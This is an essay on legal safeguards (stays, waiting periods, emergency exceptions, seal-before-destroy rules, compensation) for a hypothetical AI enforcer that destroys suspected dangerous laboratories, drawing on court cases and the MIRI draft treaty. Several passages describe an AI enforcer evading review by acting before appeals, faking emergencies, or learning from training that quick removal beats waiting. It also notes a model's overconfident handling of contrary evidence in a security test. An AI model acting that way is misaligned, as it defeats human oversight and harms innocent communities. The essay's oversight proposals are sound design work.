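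The law professor Christopher Walker, who clerked for Justice Kennedy in the term of the *Nken* decision, replied to the study in *Does the Legal Standard Matter?* He agreed that courts should adopt the sliding scale. He thought wrongful removals were worse than delays and may even be less efficient, because removing people and then bringing them back can cost more than letting them wait. He also proposed that when the government opposes a stay, it should have to promise to help the person return if the appeal succeeds. If it would not promise, judges should presume that the harm is irreparable. An AI enforcer could face the same requirement. Before demolishing the laboratory, it would have to promise to restore what the community had lost if the appeal succeeded. Where it could not, as with a unique strain, the tribunal would treat the harm as irreparable without further argument.

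The 27% and 57% error rates reported by Marouf and colleagues are shares of the appeals that later succeeded, not shares of the refused stays, as Walker describes them. On the study's figures, only roughly 5% or 6% of refusals went to people who eventually won. Most refusals therefore looked correct in the end, which helps explain how judges could refuse stays to half the eventual winners without noticing. The 5% or 6% figure is also close to the 5% chance in the laboratory example, where the right decision depended on how much harm delay would do.

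### Who estimates the chance of error

If the enforcer supplies p, it will usually be small, because the enforcer has just concluded that the laboratory is guilty. An enforcer that is 99.9% confident will put the expected loss from going ahead at 1 unit and accept a suspension only if the loss from delay is about 1 unit or less. Its confidence is poor evidence of its accuracy, as Claude Mythos 5's treatment of contrary evidence during its security test illustrates. Human enforcers have a similar problem. Marouf and colleagues found 44 cases in which government lawyers eventually asked the court to send the matter back for reconsideration, and in 33 of them the lawyers had opposed a stay.

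A tribunal would be more impartial, but the study gives little reason to trust a tribunal's first impressions either. Judges rule on stays before either side has developed its arguments. They may also be overconfident. In an experiment that Marouf and colleagues cite, 87.7% of a group of American magistrate judges believed that at least half of their peers had higher reversal rates than they did. The researchers suggest that judges should record how sure they are each time they refuse a stay, and later learn how the appeal ended. The same rule would be easy to apply to an AI enforcer, which could state its estimate of p before every irreversible action. The tribunal could then check whether the actions the AI called 99% certain were right 99% of the time. This check would work only if the tribunal also decided cases that had become moot.

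Past results are a better starting point than anyone's confidence, provided the tribunal uses results from cases that were appealed. In the invented example of 10,000 irreversible actions, the enforcer was wrong 0.1% of the time, but about one appeal in 21 came from an innocent community. With W at 1,000 and D at 20, an error rate of 0.1% gives an expected loss of 1 for going ahead and about 20 for waiting. At one in 21, the losses are about 48 and 19, so waiting becomes the better choice. The tribunal can then adjust for the facts of the case, such as a neighbour having seen vaccine trials on a visit to the laboratory.

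In the technology case, the doubt is about what the ban means. A strict test is especially harsh here because there are no past results for a question that no tribunal has decided. Marouf and colleagues, who say they are not neutral, describe a case from their own law clinic that raised a question new to the Eleventh Circuit. Another circuit had already ruled in favour of their client's position, but the government argued that, because the question was new, he could not show that he was likely to win. The court refused the stay. If an AI enforcer could rely on that argument, the first community to dispute the scope of a ban would be the least likely to keep its device until the question was decided.

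### Automatic stays in the Ninth Circuit

If nobody can estimate p well at the start, suspending enforcement in every appeal may seem safer. The Ninth Circuit has come close to doing this in deportation cases. Under a general order that its chief judge dates to 2002, a request for a stay halts deportation until the court rules on the request. Critics on the court say that since 2019, staff have generally held contested requests until the appeal itself was ready for decision.

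Maricruz Rojas-Espinoza, her partner and their two children came from Peru in January 2023 and applied for asylum. After losing before the immigration authorities, they appealed in December 2024 with a two-page request for a stay, and the automatic stay took effect. The government opposed the request in February 2025, but no judge looked at it until September. In October a panel of three judges refused the stay and declared the practice of granting automatic stays unlawful. In February 2026 a majority of the court's active judges voted to rehear the case, which set aside the panel's ruling.

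Judge Lawrence VanDyke argued against automatic stays in his dissent from that vote, in the Ninth Circuit's *Rojas-Espinoza v. Bondi* (2026). He said that *Nken* forbids courts to suspend enforcement reflexively, and that the practice wrongly shifts the burden to the government. As best the court could tell, it ultimately denied relief in over 90% of cases with a contested request, so nearly all the extra time went to people with no valid claim. He also argued that the practice encourages hopeless appeals, because anyone who files gets months or years in the country, however weak the case. The court then uses the resulting number of requests as an excuse for not reading them. He wrote that if the judges were really too busy, they should refuse stays by default.

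Even on his 90% figure, one appeal in ten succeeds, so the error-cost rule still favours suspension whenever wrongful enforcement is more than nine times as bad as delay, and deportation to torture plausibly is. The incentive argument is stronger, because automatic suspension can undermine its own justification. If all 9,990 guilty targets in the invented example appealed to gain time, the share of appellants who were innocent would fall from one in 21 back to one in 1,000. The rule would then no longer favour suspending enforcement for every appellant, and the ten innocent communities would be much harder to find.

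The evidence on incentives is mixed. Marouf and colleagues found that 94% of people appealing in the Ninth Circuit and 99% in the Second asked for a stay, compared with 25% in the Eleventh. The Ninth and Second were the two circuits where a request alone prevented deportation for a time. An automatic stay seems to lead nearly everyone who appeals to ask for one, but these figures don't show that it leads more people to appeal. The Ninth Circuit now receives over half of the country's immigration appeals, but it already received almost 47% in 2011, before the change that VanDyke blames.

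On 10 March 2026 the eleven judges rehearing the case refused the family a stay and lifted the temporary one at once. In a second order in *Rojas-Espinoza v. Bondi* (2026), Chief Judge Mary Murguia wrote that neither side had asked the panel to rule on the practice and that the court was already reviewing its procedures internally. Judge Eric Tung accused his colleagues of burying the question. On 9 June, in the Ninth Circuit's *Rojas-Espinoza v. Blanche* (2026), the same panel reversed itself and granted the stay, with three judges dissenting. The majority said that, after further written argument and a hearing, it was now apparent that the family met the *Nken* test. The order did not decide the appeal itself or whether automatic stays are lawful.

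Judge Kim Wardlaw thought the reversal showed how dangerous it is to judge an appeal early, because the strength of the family's case became clear only after a full review. Tung replied that the judges already had the main written arguments in March and had not paid attention. He may be right about the cause, but that would hardly make early refusals safer, since the family still went three months without a stay that the court later decided they deserved.

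In 2014, Marouf and colleagues suggested a compromise. A request would automatically suspend enforcement, but only until judges ruled on a longer stay, and courts would set strict deadlines and quickly dismiss appeals with obvious flaws. The Ninth Circuit had the automatic suspension without the strict deadlines and quick dismissals. For an AI enforcer, the tribunal could be required to rule on the longer stay within, say, two weeks, so guilty communities would gain little from a hopeless appeal. This deadline should be easier to meet than one in the Ninth Circuit, because permanent destruction should be rare, while the Ninth Circuit receives thousands of requests a year.

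### Fixed waiting periods

Even an automatic stay protects only people who manage to file an appeal. A fixed waiting period also protects those who don't, because the enforcer must always wait a set time between deciding and acting.

India's Supreme Court imposed such periods in November 2024. Authorities in several states had been demolishing the homes of people accused of crimes, officially for breaches of building rules, in what the press called "bulldozer justice". The judges held that officials may not punish an accused person by destroying a home, and issued nationwide directions. Officials must first send the owner a notice that states the alleged breach and allows at least 15 days to reply. They must then hold a hearing and give a reasoned decision that explains why demolition is the only option and why, for example, removing part of the building would not be enough. After that they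 must wait another 15 days, so that the owner can appeal and seek a stay, or at least move out.

Owners had complained of backdated notices, so the judges required officials to also email each notice to the district administration, which sends an automatic reply recording the date. Officials must film the demolition. Those who break the rules risk punishment for contempt of court and may have to pay personally for restoring the property. The directions do not cover court-ordered demolitions, or unauthorised structures in public places such as roads and footpaths or beside railway lines and rivers. Informal settlements often stand on such land, so these exceptions leave many poor households without the waiting period.

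In March 2021 the development authority in Prayagraj, Uttar Pradesh, demolished several homes a day after the final notice reached the residents. State law gave the residents a right of appeal, but they had no time to use it. In April 2025 India's Supreme Court called the demolitions inhuman and illegal and awarded 1 million rupees (then about $12,000) for each of six homes.

A waiting period can be set without estimating p, and because it ends automatically, a guilty community can't extend it by filing more papers. It also imposes the same delay in every case, even when nobody disputes the order. A software block like the one that could hold a destructive command until the tribunal rules could also enforce the waiting period, more reliably than a court can enforce one on local officials. The period should start when the community receives the notice and the evidence, however quickly the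 enforcer reached its decision.

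## Emergencies and action taken before anyone can object

Waiting periods and stays are safe only if no serious harm occurs while people argue. On 24 December 1849, as fire spread through San Francisco, John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, had a house blown up to stop the fire. If he had needed a judge's permission first, the fire would have spread before he got it. The owners had still been carrying out their goods, and they sued him for what they could have saved. The California Supreme Court ruled against them in 1853.

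Delaying enforcement can be as irreversible as demolishing a building. If the laboratory really is making a pathogen, and the pathogen escapes on the second day of a two-week stay, no later ruling can undo the release. The tribunal's decision to wait will then have irreversibly harmed people who were not at the hearing and have nobody to appeal to.

Under the rule for weighing stays, a large enough catastrophe outweighs almost any doubt about guilt. If a guilty laboratory has a 1% chance of starting an epidemic that would cost 1,000,000 units, the expected loss from delay is 10,000, ten times the loss from destroying an innocent laboratory. The rule favours immediate destruction unless the chance of innocence is above about 91%, so even if nine out of ten suspect laboratories were innocent, the enforcer should under this rule destroy all ten.

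People put up with fire alarms that are usually false, but a false alarm takes only ten minutes of their time. The result also depends heavily on the million-unit estimate. That estimate comes from the enforcer, and we may never learn whether it was right, since a destroyed laboratory won't start an epidemic whether it was guilty or not. In San Francisco everyone could see the flames, and the house would probably have burned anyway. An AI enforcer would more often be acting on an inference from purchases and gene sequences, against a building that would otherwise have stood for decades.

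### Forty-seven barrels of poultry

The leading American case on destroying property before a hearing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908). In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors told a cold storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry for destruction, which they said had gone bad. A city ordinance ordered inspectors to destroy unfit food at once and gave the owner no hearing. When the company refused, the inspectors shut down its whole warehouse, which took in about $20,000 worth of goods a day, to force it to comply. The company sued, arguing that the Constitution required a hearing before the destruction.

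The justices upheld the ordinance. (They called the closure of the warehouse "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but the company's lawyer had chosen not to press that point.) Because someone might eat bad food kept for sale, officials could destroy it before a hearing. The owner could get a hearing afterwards by suing them for damages. In that suit, the inspectors could not rely on their own finding. They would have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit, or pay for it.

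The company's lawyer made two objections that still apply to an AI enforcer. He argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry was in a freezer and would have kept until a hearing. The Court left it largely to legislators to decide whether that mattered. He also argued that destroying the poultry would destroy the only proof that it was good, so the owner would lose the later suit.

The Court's rule partly answers the objection about proof, because losing evidence hurts the side with the burden of proof, which here was the inspectors. But a jury would have heard the inspectors describe what they saw and smelled, while the owner had no barrel to show. A tribunal that has little except an AI enforcer's own records will likewise tend to accept the enforcer's account of the danger.

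The Court relied on *Lawton v. Steele* (1894), which let New York officers destroy illegal fishing nets. The nets were cheap, and the justices warned in that case that it would be dangerous to let a customs officer destroy something as valuable as a smuggler's ship. That warning applies more to a laboratory than to some barrels of poultry.

The Court also assumed that a suit for damages would adequately protect the owner. Chicago's lawyers had cited *Miller v. Horton* (1891), in which Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge in Massachusetts, held that members of a town health board must pay for a horse they had killed. State commissioners had ordered the killing because they wrongly believed the horse had glanders, a contagious disease. The board's good faith was no defence. Today American officials can usually avoid paying damages personally unless they violated a clearly established right.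 The later hearing that justified destroying property first therefore offers less protection than it did in 1908, though courts still cite the decision.

Poultry has a market price, and the owner could sue Chicago's inspectors. An AI enforcer owns nothing, so a framework that let it destroy property before anyone could object would have to name, before the first emergency, someone to pay for the loss.

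### Osirak and El-Shifa

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to operate. Israel said Iraq meant to use it for weapons, and argued that this was the last chance to destroy it safely, because once the reactor was running, an attack could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. International inspectors had reported no breach of Iraq's obligations.

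Only twelve days after Israel's raid on Iraq, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487* (1981) condemned the attack and declared Iraq "entitled to appropriate redress". All 15 council members voted in favour, including the United States, Israel's closest ally. But the resolution set no amount or deadline and created no body to assess the claim. Israel reportedly agreed to compensate the family of a French engineer killed in the raid, but there is no record that it paid Iraq. Iraqi politicians were still asking for the money around 2010. The council had the power to make a state pay, and used it after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, when it created a commission that eventually paid out about $52 billion from Iraq's oil revenues.

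Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Some think it led Saddam Hussein to start a larger programme in secret. If so, Israel gained less by acting first than it believed, and an enforcer that destroys one laboratory may similarly lead the next community to hide its own.

In the second case, no court would examine the decision. On 20 August 1998, two weeks after bombings at the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania killed more than 200 people, US cruise missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials linked the factory to Osama bin Laden and to an ingredient of nerve gas, relying partly on a soil sample. The owner, Salah Idris, denied both claims, and a chemist working for him found no trace of the chemical in other samples from the site. Sudan asked for a UN investigation, but the United States opposed it and it never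 took place. The factory had produced a large share of Sudan's medicines, so if the Americans were wrong, their mistake also harmed patients who had nothing to do with the dispute.

Idris sued for $50 million. In 2004, a federal appeals court held that judges could not second-guess the president's decision to treat the factory as enemy property. In a separate case, he asked the courts to declare that the United States had broken international law by refusing to compensate him and that its accusations were false, and to order it to retract them. The appeals court in Washington dismissed that case in 2010, reasoning that a ruling would require judges to decide whether the attack was justified, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The case wasn't moot, since a retraction would have been worth a great deal to him.

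The United States had also frozen about $24 million of Idris's money in 1998. He sued over that too, and in May 1999 the government released the money instead of defending the freeze in court. It admitted no error, and its evidence for the freeze may have differed from its evidence for the strike. Still, the freeze could be undone, and Idris had his money back within nine months. He argued over the factory for twelve years without getting a ruling on the facts. A framework that allows emergency action should therefore state plainly that the tribunal may decide whether the emergency was real.

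### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Some AI researchers want states to be able to destroy things before anyone can object, in order to prevent human extinction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, argue that building a superintelligence with present methods would cause human extinction. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* to show how governments might prevent this. States would enforce the treaty, rather than an AI, but they would face the same choice between acting immediately and waiting to hear objections.

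Article XI covers ordinary disputes. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If this doesn't settle the dispute, the accuser can take it to an Executive Council of 15 states, which decides most matters by majority. The council can order more monitoring, make a violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force.

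Article XII lets a member state act without asking the council. If there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to start, a member may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. Under the draft, these "Protective Actions" must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions and other pressure must come first, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". The member must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The council then reviews every action, even if nobody complains.

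The treaty sets a low threshold for using force. Under Article II, states must assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence. One limit is a training run of a trillion trillion operations, so evidence of a larger run also counts as evidence that the developer is pursuing superintelligence. Only the prohibited activity has to be imminent, so a member could bomb a data centre years before it could produce anything dangerous, though it would have to defend the attack as necessary.

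In notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a separate text with similar articles, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give their reasons for allowing fast action. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous and that humanity might not recover from a failure. A country that broke the agreement using chips it already had might also succeed before others could intervene. They think authorising force openly strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to write rules against misuse.

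They do want review to come first where possible. They set deadlines of hours and days, hoping that states will wait for a ruling before attacking, and they give a state five days to answer instead of the ten allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

If they are right about the danger, the case for speed is very strong, but it does not explain why the owner of a data centre bombed by mistake should get nothing afterwards. The draft treaty has no clause on restoration or compensation. If the council finds that an attack was unnecessary or badly aimed, it can use the measures in Article XI, which were designed for states that break the AI rules. It could make the attacker surrender chips, but the draft gives it no express power to make anyone rebuild what was destroyed. Articles XI and XII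 of the agreement by Scher and colleagues have the same gap. Victims outside the treaty are worse off still, because only members can file a complaint.

The reviewers also have a stake in the result. The draft treaty gives five of the council's seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and has no rule to stop an attacker from voting on its own case. MIRI's *Summary* explains that the council in the separate agreement would at first consist of the United States and China and act by unanimous consent. If either country bombed the wrong building, the council apparently could not find it at fault without that country's consent. Both texts are only proposals, and a compensation clause would be easy to add. An independent reviewer would be harder to get, because the ban depends on the powers least likely to accept one.

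### When an enforcer may act first

A framework that never let the enforcer act first could allow a preventable catastrophe. If the enforcer could act first whenever it saw an emergency, the right of appeal would depend on its judgement alone. A defensible exception would have six conditions:

1. The last chance to prevent the harm will pass before the tribunal can rule, even at an emergency hearing.
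2. The harm would be far greater than the loss from a wrongful destruction, and the evidence for it is strong.
3. No measure that can be undone would contain the danger until the ruling.
4. The enforcer did not create the urgency itself.
5. The enforcer preserves whatever evidence it safely can.
6. The tribunal promptly reviews every use of the exception, whether or not anyone appeals.

Fewer dangers will count as imminent if the tribunal can sit at short notice. Imminence depends on when the last chance to prevent the harm will pass, because the harm itself may come much later. For example, a guilty laboratory might be about to send its pathogen to a hundred hidden sites, after which nobody could stop an epidemic still months away. Israel made this kind of argument about the Osirak reactor, and it is easy to apply too widely, since most projects get harder to stop as they go on. The enforcer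 should therefore have to state what event would end its chance to act and when it expected that event, so the tribunal can check afterwards whether the deadline was real.

The requirement of strong evidence is meant to prevent an enforcer from destroying ten laboratories to stop one. A framework might forbid destruction whenever the community is more likely innocent than guilty. This rule would sometimes allow a disaster that acting on weaker evidence would have prevented. That risk seems acceptable when the estimate of the disaster comes from the party that wants to act. Destroying the poultry in Chicago would have failed the test on reversible measures, since locking the freezer would have kept it away from customers.

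Urgency that the enforcer itself creates is harder to deal with. If the enforcer watches a laboratory for three weeks and tells the tribunal only on the last night, it has caused the emergency. But the pathogen may still be real, and forbidding the enforcer to act would endanger the neighbours because of its delay. The enforcer should therefore still be allowed to act, but the tribunal should treat the destruction as a violation and discipline those responsible. The enforcer could avoid this by informing the tribunal as soon as its suspicion became serious, so that the judges would know the case before the emergency arrived.

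After the El-Shifa strike, each side had its own soil samples and there was no longer a working factory to inspect. An enforcer that can get machines into a laboratory to burn it can often copy the notebooks first and give sealed samples to a third party. If even a sealed sample would be too dangerous, the enforcer can record the genetic sequence instead. If the enforcer kept no evidence and had no good excuse, the tribunal should presume the community innocent. This follows from the rule in the Chicago case that whoever destroys something must prove it was dangerous.

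The draft treaty is right to make review automatic, but it sets no deadline. The reviewers should also decide separately whether the enforcer had good reason to see an emergency and whether the community was in fact innocent. In Holmes's case about the horse, the health board had acted in good faith, and the owner still deserved to be paid. Likewise, an innocent community should get a remedy even if the enforcer was blameless, and a reckless enforcer should face discipline even if the laboratory turns out to have been guilty.

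### Racing the court

Some enforcers hurry even when there is no emergency, because a court might stop them if they waited. In June 2026 the Allahabad High Court, the highest court in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, stayed a demolition by the Lucknow Development Authority. Officials had carried out what the court called a selective demolition while an appeal was pending. The court thought the action appeared to be in bad faith, and it warned one official that it would consider penal action under the state's planning law (Upadhyay, 2026, *'Prima Facie Mala Fide'*).

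India's Supreme Court has ordered officials nationwide to wait before demolishing buildings. The Allahabad High Court had also once issued a general order covering the whole state, after noticing how many people complained that officials had demolished their buildings before the time for an appeal ran out. Complaints have continued. In June 2026, 19 months after the Supreme Court's order, a fire killed 15 people in a building in Lucknow, and the owner says that officials then demolished it before the 15-day waiting period was over. Upadhyay (2026), in *Allahabad High Court Rejects Building Owner's Writ Petition Against Demolition Order*, reports that in August the judges refused to hear his petition but gave him a week to file an ordinary appeal, although the building had already been demolished.

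An enforcer can defeat review without disobeying a court order by acting before anyone can appeal. The Supreme Court of India's *M/S Chopra Hotels Private Limited versus Harbinder Singh Sekhon & Ors* (2026) concerned a hotel in Jalandhar that the city wanted to demolish over the space in front of it. A court had protected the building until a lower court decided the owner's appeal. The lower court dismissed the appeal at 5 p.m. on 17 March, and demolition began at 5.30. The owner reached the High Court that evening, and the state's lawyer promised to stop the work. The city had already sealed the building, so it is hard to see what harm waiting another day would have done. In April the Supreme Court held that the owner had a right to be heard on the building rules behind the dispute, but it did not decide whether the hotel complied with them.

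The protection had ended with the appeal, which left no time to seek more. A stay should therefore continue for a short fixed period after the community loses, so it can ask a higher body for an extension. Enforcers can also exploit times when a tribunal isn't sitting. In a case before the Delhi High Court, an owner alleged that officials demolished part of a property in September 2025, when the local appeal tribunal could not hear requests for a stay. If an AI enforcer could act whenever the judges were unavailable, it would have a reason to prefer those times. Its waiting period should therefore pause until the tribunal can sit.

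### Deterring a machine and its operators

Courts punish this kind of haste by looking for bad faith, which would be hard to find in an AI. A framework could instead penalise any irreversible measure taken while an appeal or waiting period was running, regardless of intent, unless the emergency conditions applied. The enforcer's records would usually show the timing. The penalty should apply even if the community was guilty. Otherwise, an enforcer that is usually right could ignore appeals and usually escape punishment, and when it was wrong, its action might have destroyed the evidence.

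A penalty deters if its size, multiplied by the chance that someone imposes it, exceeds the gain from acting early. That gain may include approval. Verdictum's *Allahabad High Highlights 'Flouting Order' Culture While Issuing Notice To Officials* describes another demolition that violated a court order, in which a judge remarked that police and civil officials seemed to take pride in flouting the courts. An AI could acquire a similar tendency from training that rewards it for removing threats quickly. An occasional penalty for ignoring an appeal would then be too small to deter it. Its designers would have to make sure that evading review always scored worse than leaving the threat in place.

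A system trained this way might still learn to describe more situations as emergencies. The tribunal should therefore track how often the enforcer uses the exception and how often the deadlines it named were real.

The people who run the enforcer are easier to deter, provided the tribunal can tell who was responsible. In August 2026 the Allahabad court was considering contempt proceedings over a house in Varanasi that was demolished despite an order to leave things as they were. LiveLaw's *'Paradoxical'* (2026) reports that the authorities gave conflicting accounts of who had done it. With an AI enforcer, the developer, the operator and the supplier of the sensor data could blame one another. The framework could avoid this by naming one responsible operator in advance and holding a deposit that the operator loses if the enforcer evades review. Very heavy penalties might make operators hesitate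 in a real emergency, so those who met all six conditions should keep their deposit. Compensation for an innocent community would then have to come from a common fund.

The software lock that holds destructive commands for the tribunal could supplement these penalties if it had an emergency override. Each use would alert the judges and send them a copy of the evidence, and the enforcer could not use the override again until they had reviewed that use. An enforcer that faked an emergency would then be less able to respond to a real one, which should matter to any system that is trying to do its task. If two real emergencies came close together, a judge would have to be on call to release the second command.

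## Requiring reversible measures first

A stay protects the community that appeals but, like a waiting period, leaves the neighbours exposed to whatever the enforcer was trying to stop. If the enforcer could contain the danger with a measure that a tribunal could later undo, the appeal could go ahead without much risk to the neighbours. The reversible-first rule requires the enforcer to use such a measure whenever one would contain the danger, and to wait for the tribunal before destroying anything. Last-resort destruction is then left for emergencies that no reversible measure can contain.

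### Why an open choice has value

The basic argument comes from economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, considered a government deciding whether to build on wild land. The government can preserve the land this year and still build next year, but it can't get the wild land back once it has built. If it expects to learn more in the meantime, preserving the land has extra value because the government will be able to act on what it learns. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value. Henry showed that a planner who decides as if average outcomes were certain will choose the irreversible course too often.

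Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building today has an expected profit of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, the expected profit is $773. Waiting is better, even though building today has a positive expected profit, because the firm gives up a year of sales but avoids owning a factory that loses money if the price falls.

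In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) concludes from this work that AI systems designed to maximise expected utility will commit too early, because they treat each decision as a single calculation. That would be true of an enforcer that compared only "destroy" with "do nothing". But a system that plans ahead can include the value of waiting in its calculation, as Dixit and Pindyck did. An enforcer can therefore follow the argument for reversible measures and still maximise expected value, as long as it counts what it might learn before it has to decide.

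The economists' argument for waiting works only if there is something to learn from the appeal and waiting does not itself close off choices. Sealing a laboratory would be pointless if the tribunal always agreed with the enforcer, and an epidemic during the appeal would remove options that waiting was meant to preserve. In this setting, the argument therefore supports sealing the laboratory during the appeal rather than leaving it open.

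### Sealing the laboratory

In the earlier example, the laboratory had a 5% chance of being innocent, and destroying an innocent laboratory would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The error-cost rule favoured destruction if delaying the destruction of a guilty laboratory would cause a loss of 100 units. That comparison left out a third option, in which the enforcer seals the building and guards it until the tribunal rules. This would cause a loss of 30 units if the laboratory is innocent, mostly in research time, and 10 if it is guilty, from the expense of the guards and the small chance that the pathogen escapes anyway.

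| | Cost if innocent (5%) | Cost if guilty (95%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy now | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| Wait, unprotected | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Seal until the ruling | 30 | 10 | 11 |

The last figure is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 10, or 1.5 + 9.5. Sealing is easily the best option, even though an enforcer that knew whether the laboratory was guilty would never choose it, because it would destroy a guilty laboratory and leave an innocent one alone.

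In general, sealing is better than destroying when

p × (W − I) > (1 − p) × G

where p is the chance of innocence, W is the loss from destroying an innocent laboratory, I is the cost of sealing an innocent one, and G is the cost of sealing a guilty one. The left side is what sealing saves when the enforcer is wrong, and the right side is what it costs when the enforcer is right. Changing one number at a time gives the points at which the answer reverses.

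| Change | Better course |
|---|---|
| Chance of innocence below about 1% | Destroy |
| Chance of innocence above 75% | Wait, unprotected |
| Loss from destroying an innocent laboratory below 220 | Destroy |
| Cost of sealing a guilty laboratory above about 51 | Destroy |
| Cost of unprotected delay below about 12 | Wait, unprotected |

The first row shows why a framework needs a rule and can't just leave the calculation to the enforcer. To an enforcer that is 99.9% sure of guilt, sealing looks about ten times as bad as destruction. Under a reversible-first rule, the enforcer must seal if a seal would hold, however confident it is of guilt, and the tribunal decides the rest.

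How well the seal must hold depends on the pathogen. If the 10 units consist entirely of the remaining risk of escape, the seal prevents 90% of the harm that an unprotected delay would cause, and it would be better than destruction even if it prevented only half. If the epidemic would be a hundred times as harmful, the seal has to prevent about 99.5%, so the case for sealing the worst pathogens depends on near-perfect containment.

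The example also assumes that the tribunal makes no mistakes. If it wrongly condemned one innocent laboratory in ten, the expected harm from sealing would rise from 11 units to 16. If it also freed one guilty laboratory in a hundred, and each of those went on to do 1,000 units of harm, the total would be about 26. A longer appeal would also increase the harm. If the original 11 units cover six months and the harm grows steadily, sealing for 13.7 months, the recent median for US agency appeals, would do about 25 units of harm. Sealing would have to last more than two years to do as much expected harm as destruction.

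### Substitutes in the three cases

To contain the laboratory, the enforcer could lock and guard the building, stop deliveries of growth medium and station inspectors inside. But sealing the building carelessly could destroy the research. The enforcer would have to leave the power on, because the strains will die if the freezers thaw. Some staff would also need supervised access, because live cultures and animals need daily care.

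For a larger plant, the enforcer could remove an essential part and store it elsewhere. Iran accepted both reversible and irreversible measures under its 2015 nuclear agreement. It moved about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges into internationally monitored storage, where they remained usable. It also removed the core of its reactor at Arak and filled the core with concrete.

In the technology case, a third party could store the devices and hold the designs in escrow. Software companies already deposit source code with an independent agent, who gives it to customers if the company fails. For a dangerous design, the agent could encrypt the files and divide the key among five holders, using a method known since 1979, so that any three shares could unlock the files but two would reveal nothing. Neither the enforcer nor the community should control three shares, and the enforcer should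 not be able to block a release alone. Neither escrow nor erasing the designs would uncover hidden copies or remove what engineers know.

In the settlement case, the enforcer could sometimes avoid moving anyone by fencing off the contaminated ground and bringing in clean water. If people did have to leave, it could evacuate them temporarily, guard the empty houses and keep others from settling there. A community becomes harder to reassemble with each month, so an evacuation is reversible only for a while. The enforcer should have to estimate at the start how long that will be, and the tribunal should rule within that time.

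### Seal now, demolish after the hearing

The Israeli High Court of Justice imposed a version of the rule in *Association for Civil Rights v. Central District Commander* (HCJ 358/88, 1989). Regulation 119, a British emergency regulation from 1945 that remained in force in the West Bank and Gaza, allowed a military commander to confiscate and demolish a house if he suspected that someone had fired a gun or thrown a bomb from it. He could also demolish houses in a place where some residents had committed violent offences. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel wanted residents to have notice, a chance to raise objections with the commander, and then 48 hours to petition the court.

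The army replied that it usually let residents object before it demolished a house. But after killings, serious woundings and firebomb attacks, it wanted to demolish immediately, because it believed that quick punishment deterred more people. During the hearing, the judges suggested a compromise: the army could seal a house at once but demolish it only after the residents had been able to object. The association's lawyer agreed, but the Minister of Defence refused.

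The judges still required a hearing before demolition. Meir Shamgar, the court's president, wrote that a demolition cannot be undone, so a later hearing has little practical value. If the army needed to act on the spot, it was enough to take reversible action, "such as eviction and sealing", and leave demolition until after the judicial decision. The army also had to tell the residents of a sealed house that they could still object. Shamgar made one exception, for military operations in progress, such as clearing an obstacle or responding to an attack.

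The ruling separates the need to act quickly from the need to destroy, which the army had treated as the same thing. This case was easier than the laboratory case because the army wanted speed for deterrence, and nobody argued that a sealed house would still endanger people. With a pathogen, the tribunal would also have to ask whether sealing the laboratory would contain it.

The judgment doesn't discuss what sealing does to a family or how anyone would reverse it. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency, army statistics showed that soldiers had demolished 230 homes in the nearly 20 months before the ruling and sealed another 102 with bricks and concrete. A builder can reopen a bricked-up house, but the family has to live somewhere else until then.

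The exception for military operations later weakened the rule. In 2002 HaMoked, an Israeli human rights organisation, published a petition stating that the army had blown up two families' houses overnight without a warning or a hearing, despite the 1989 ruling. That August, the court rejected a request by 35 Palestinian families for 48 hours' warning. According to PBS, the court reasoned that a warning would give people time to set booby traps or ambush the soldiers. The judges let the military decide when to hold a hearing. An exception written for soldiers under attack came to cover houses that the army had chosen in advance. An AI enforcer would have less excuse for this, because an ambush that destroyed its machines would kill nobody.

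### Deleting a model or withdrawing it

US authorities have removed AI technology in both irreversible and reversible ways. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, has required companies to delete AI models built on data they had no right to use. Under a 2021 settlement, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete pictures it had allegedly kept after users closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. The law firm Locke Lord (2024) describes similar orders against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the software company Avast. These orders are meant to stop companies from keeping the benefit of data they took wrongly.

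How much a company loses depends on whether it can build another model. Everalbum also did business as Paravision, and a representative told reporters that Paravision's current model used no data from the photo app, according to the law firm Weil. A company whose only good data was the disputed data would lose far more. The companies were also unlikely to appeal because they had agreed to these orders in settlements, whereas a community facing an AI enforcer would have made no such agreement.

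An enforcer that wanted its decision to remain reversible could instead move a model into escrow and bar anyone from running it. This would work well for most disputes about whether a model was dangerous, but less well when the complaint is about the data. If a company has kept people's photos without permission, the storage itself wrongs them, so holding the photos in escrow prolongs part of the wrong. The tribunal might reasonably order the photos deleted early, once it is sure whose they are, and hold only the model.

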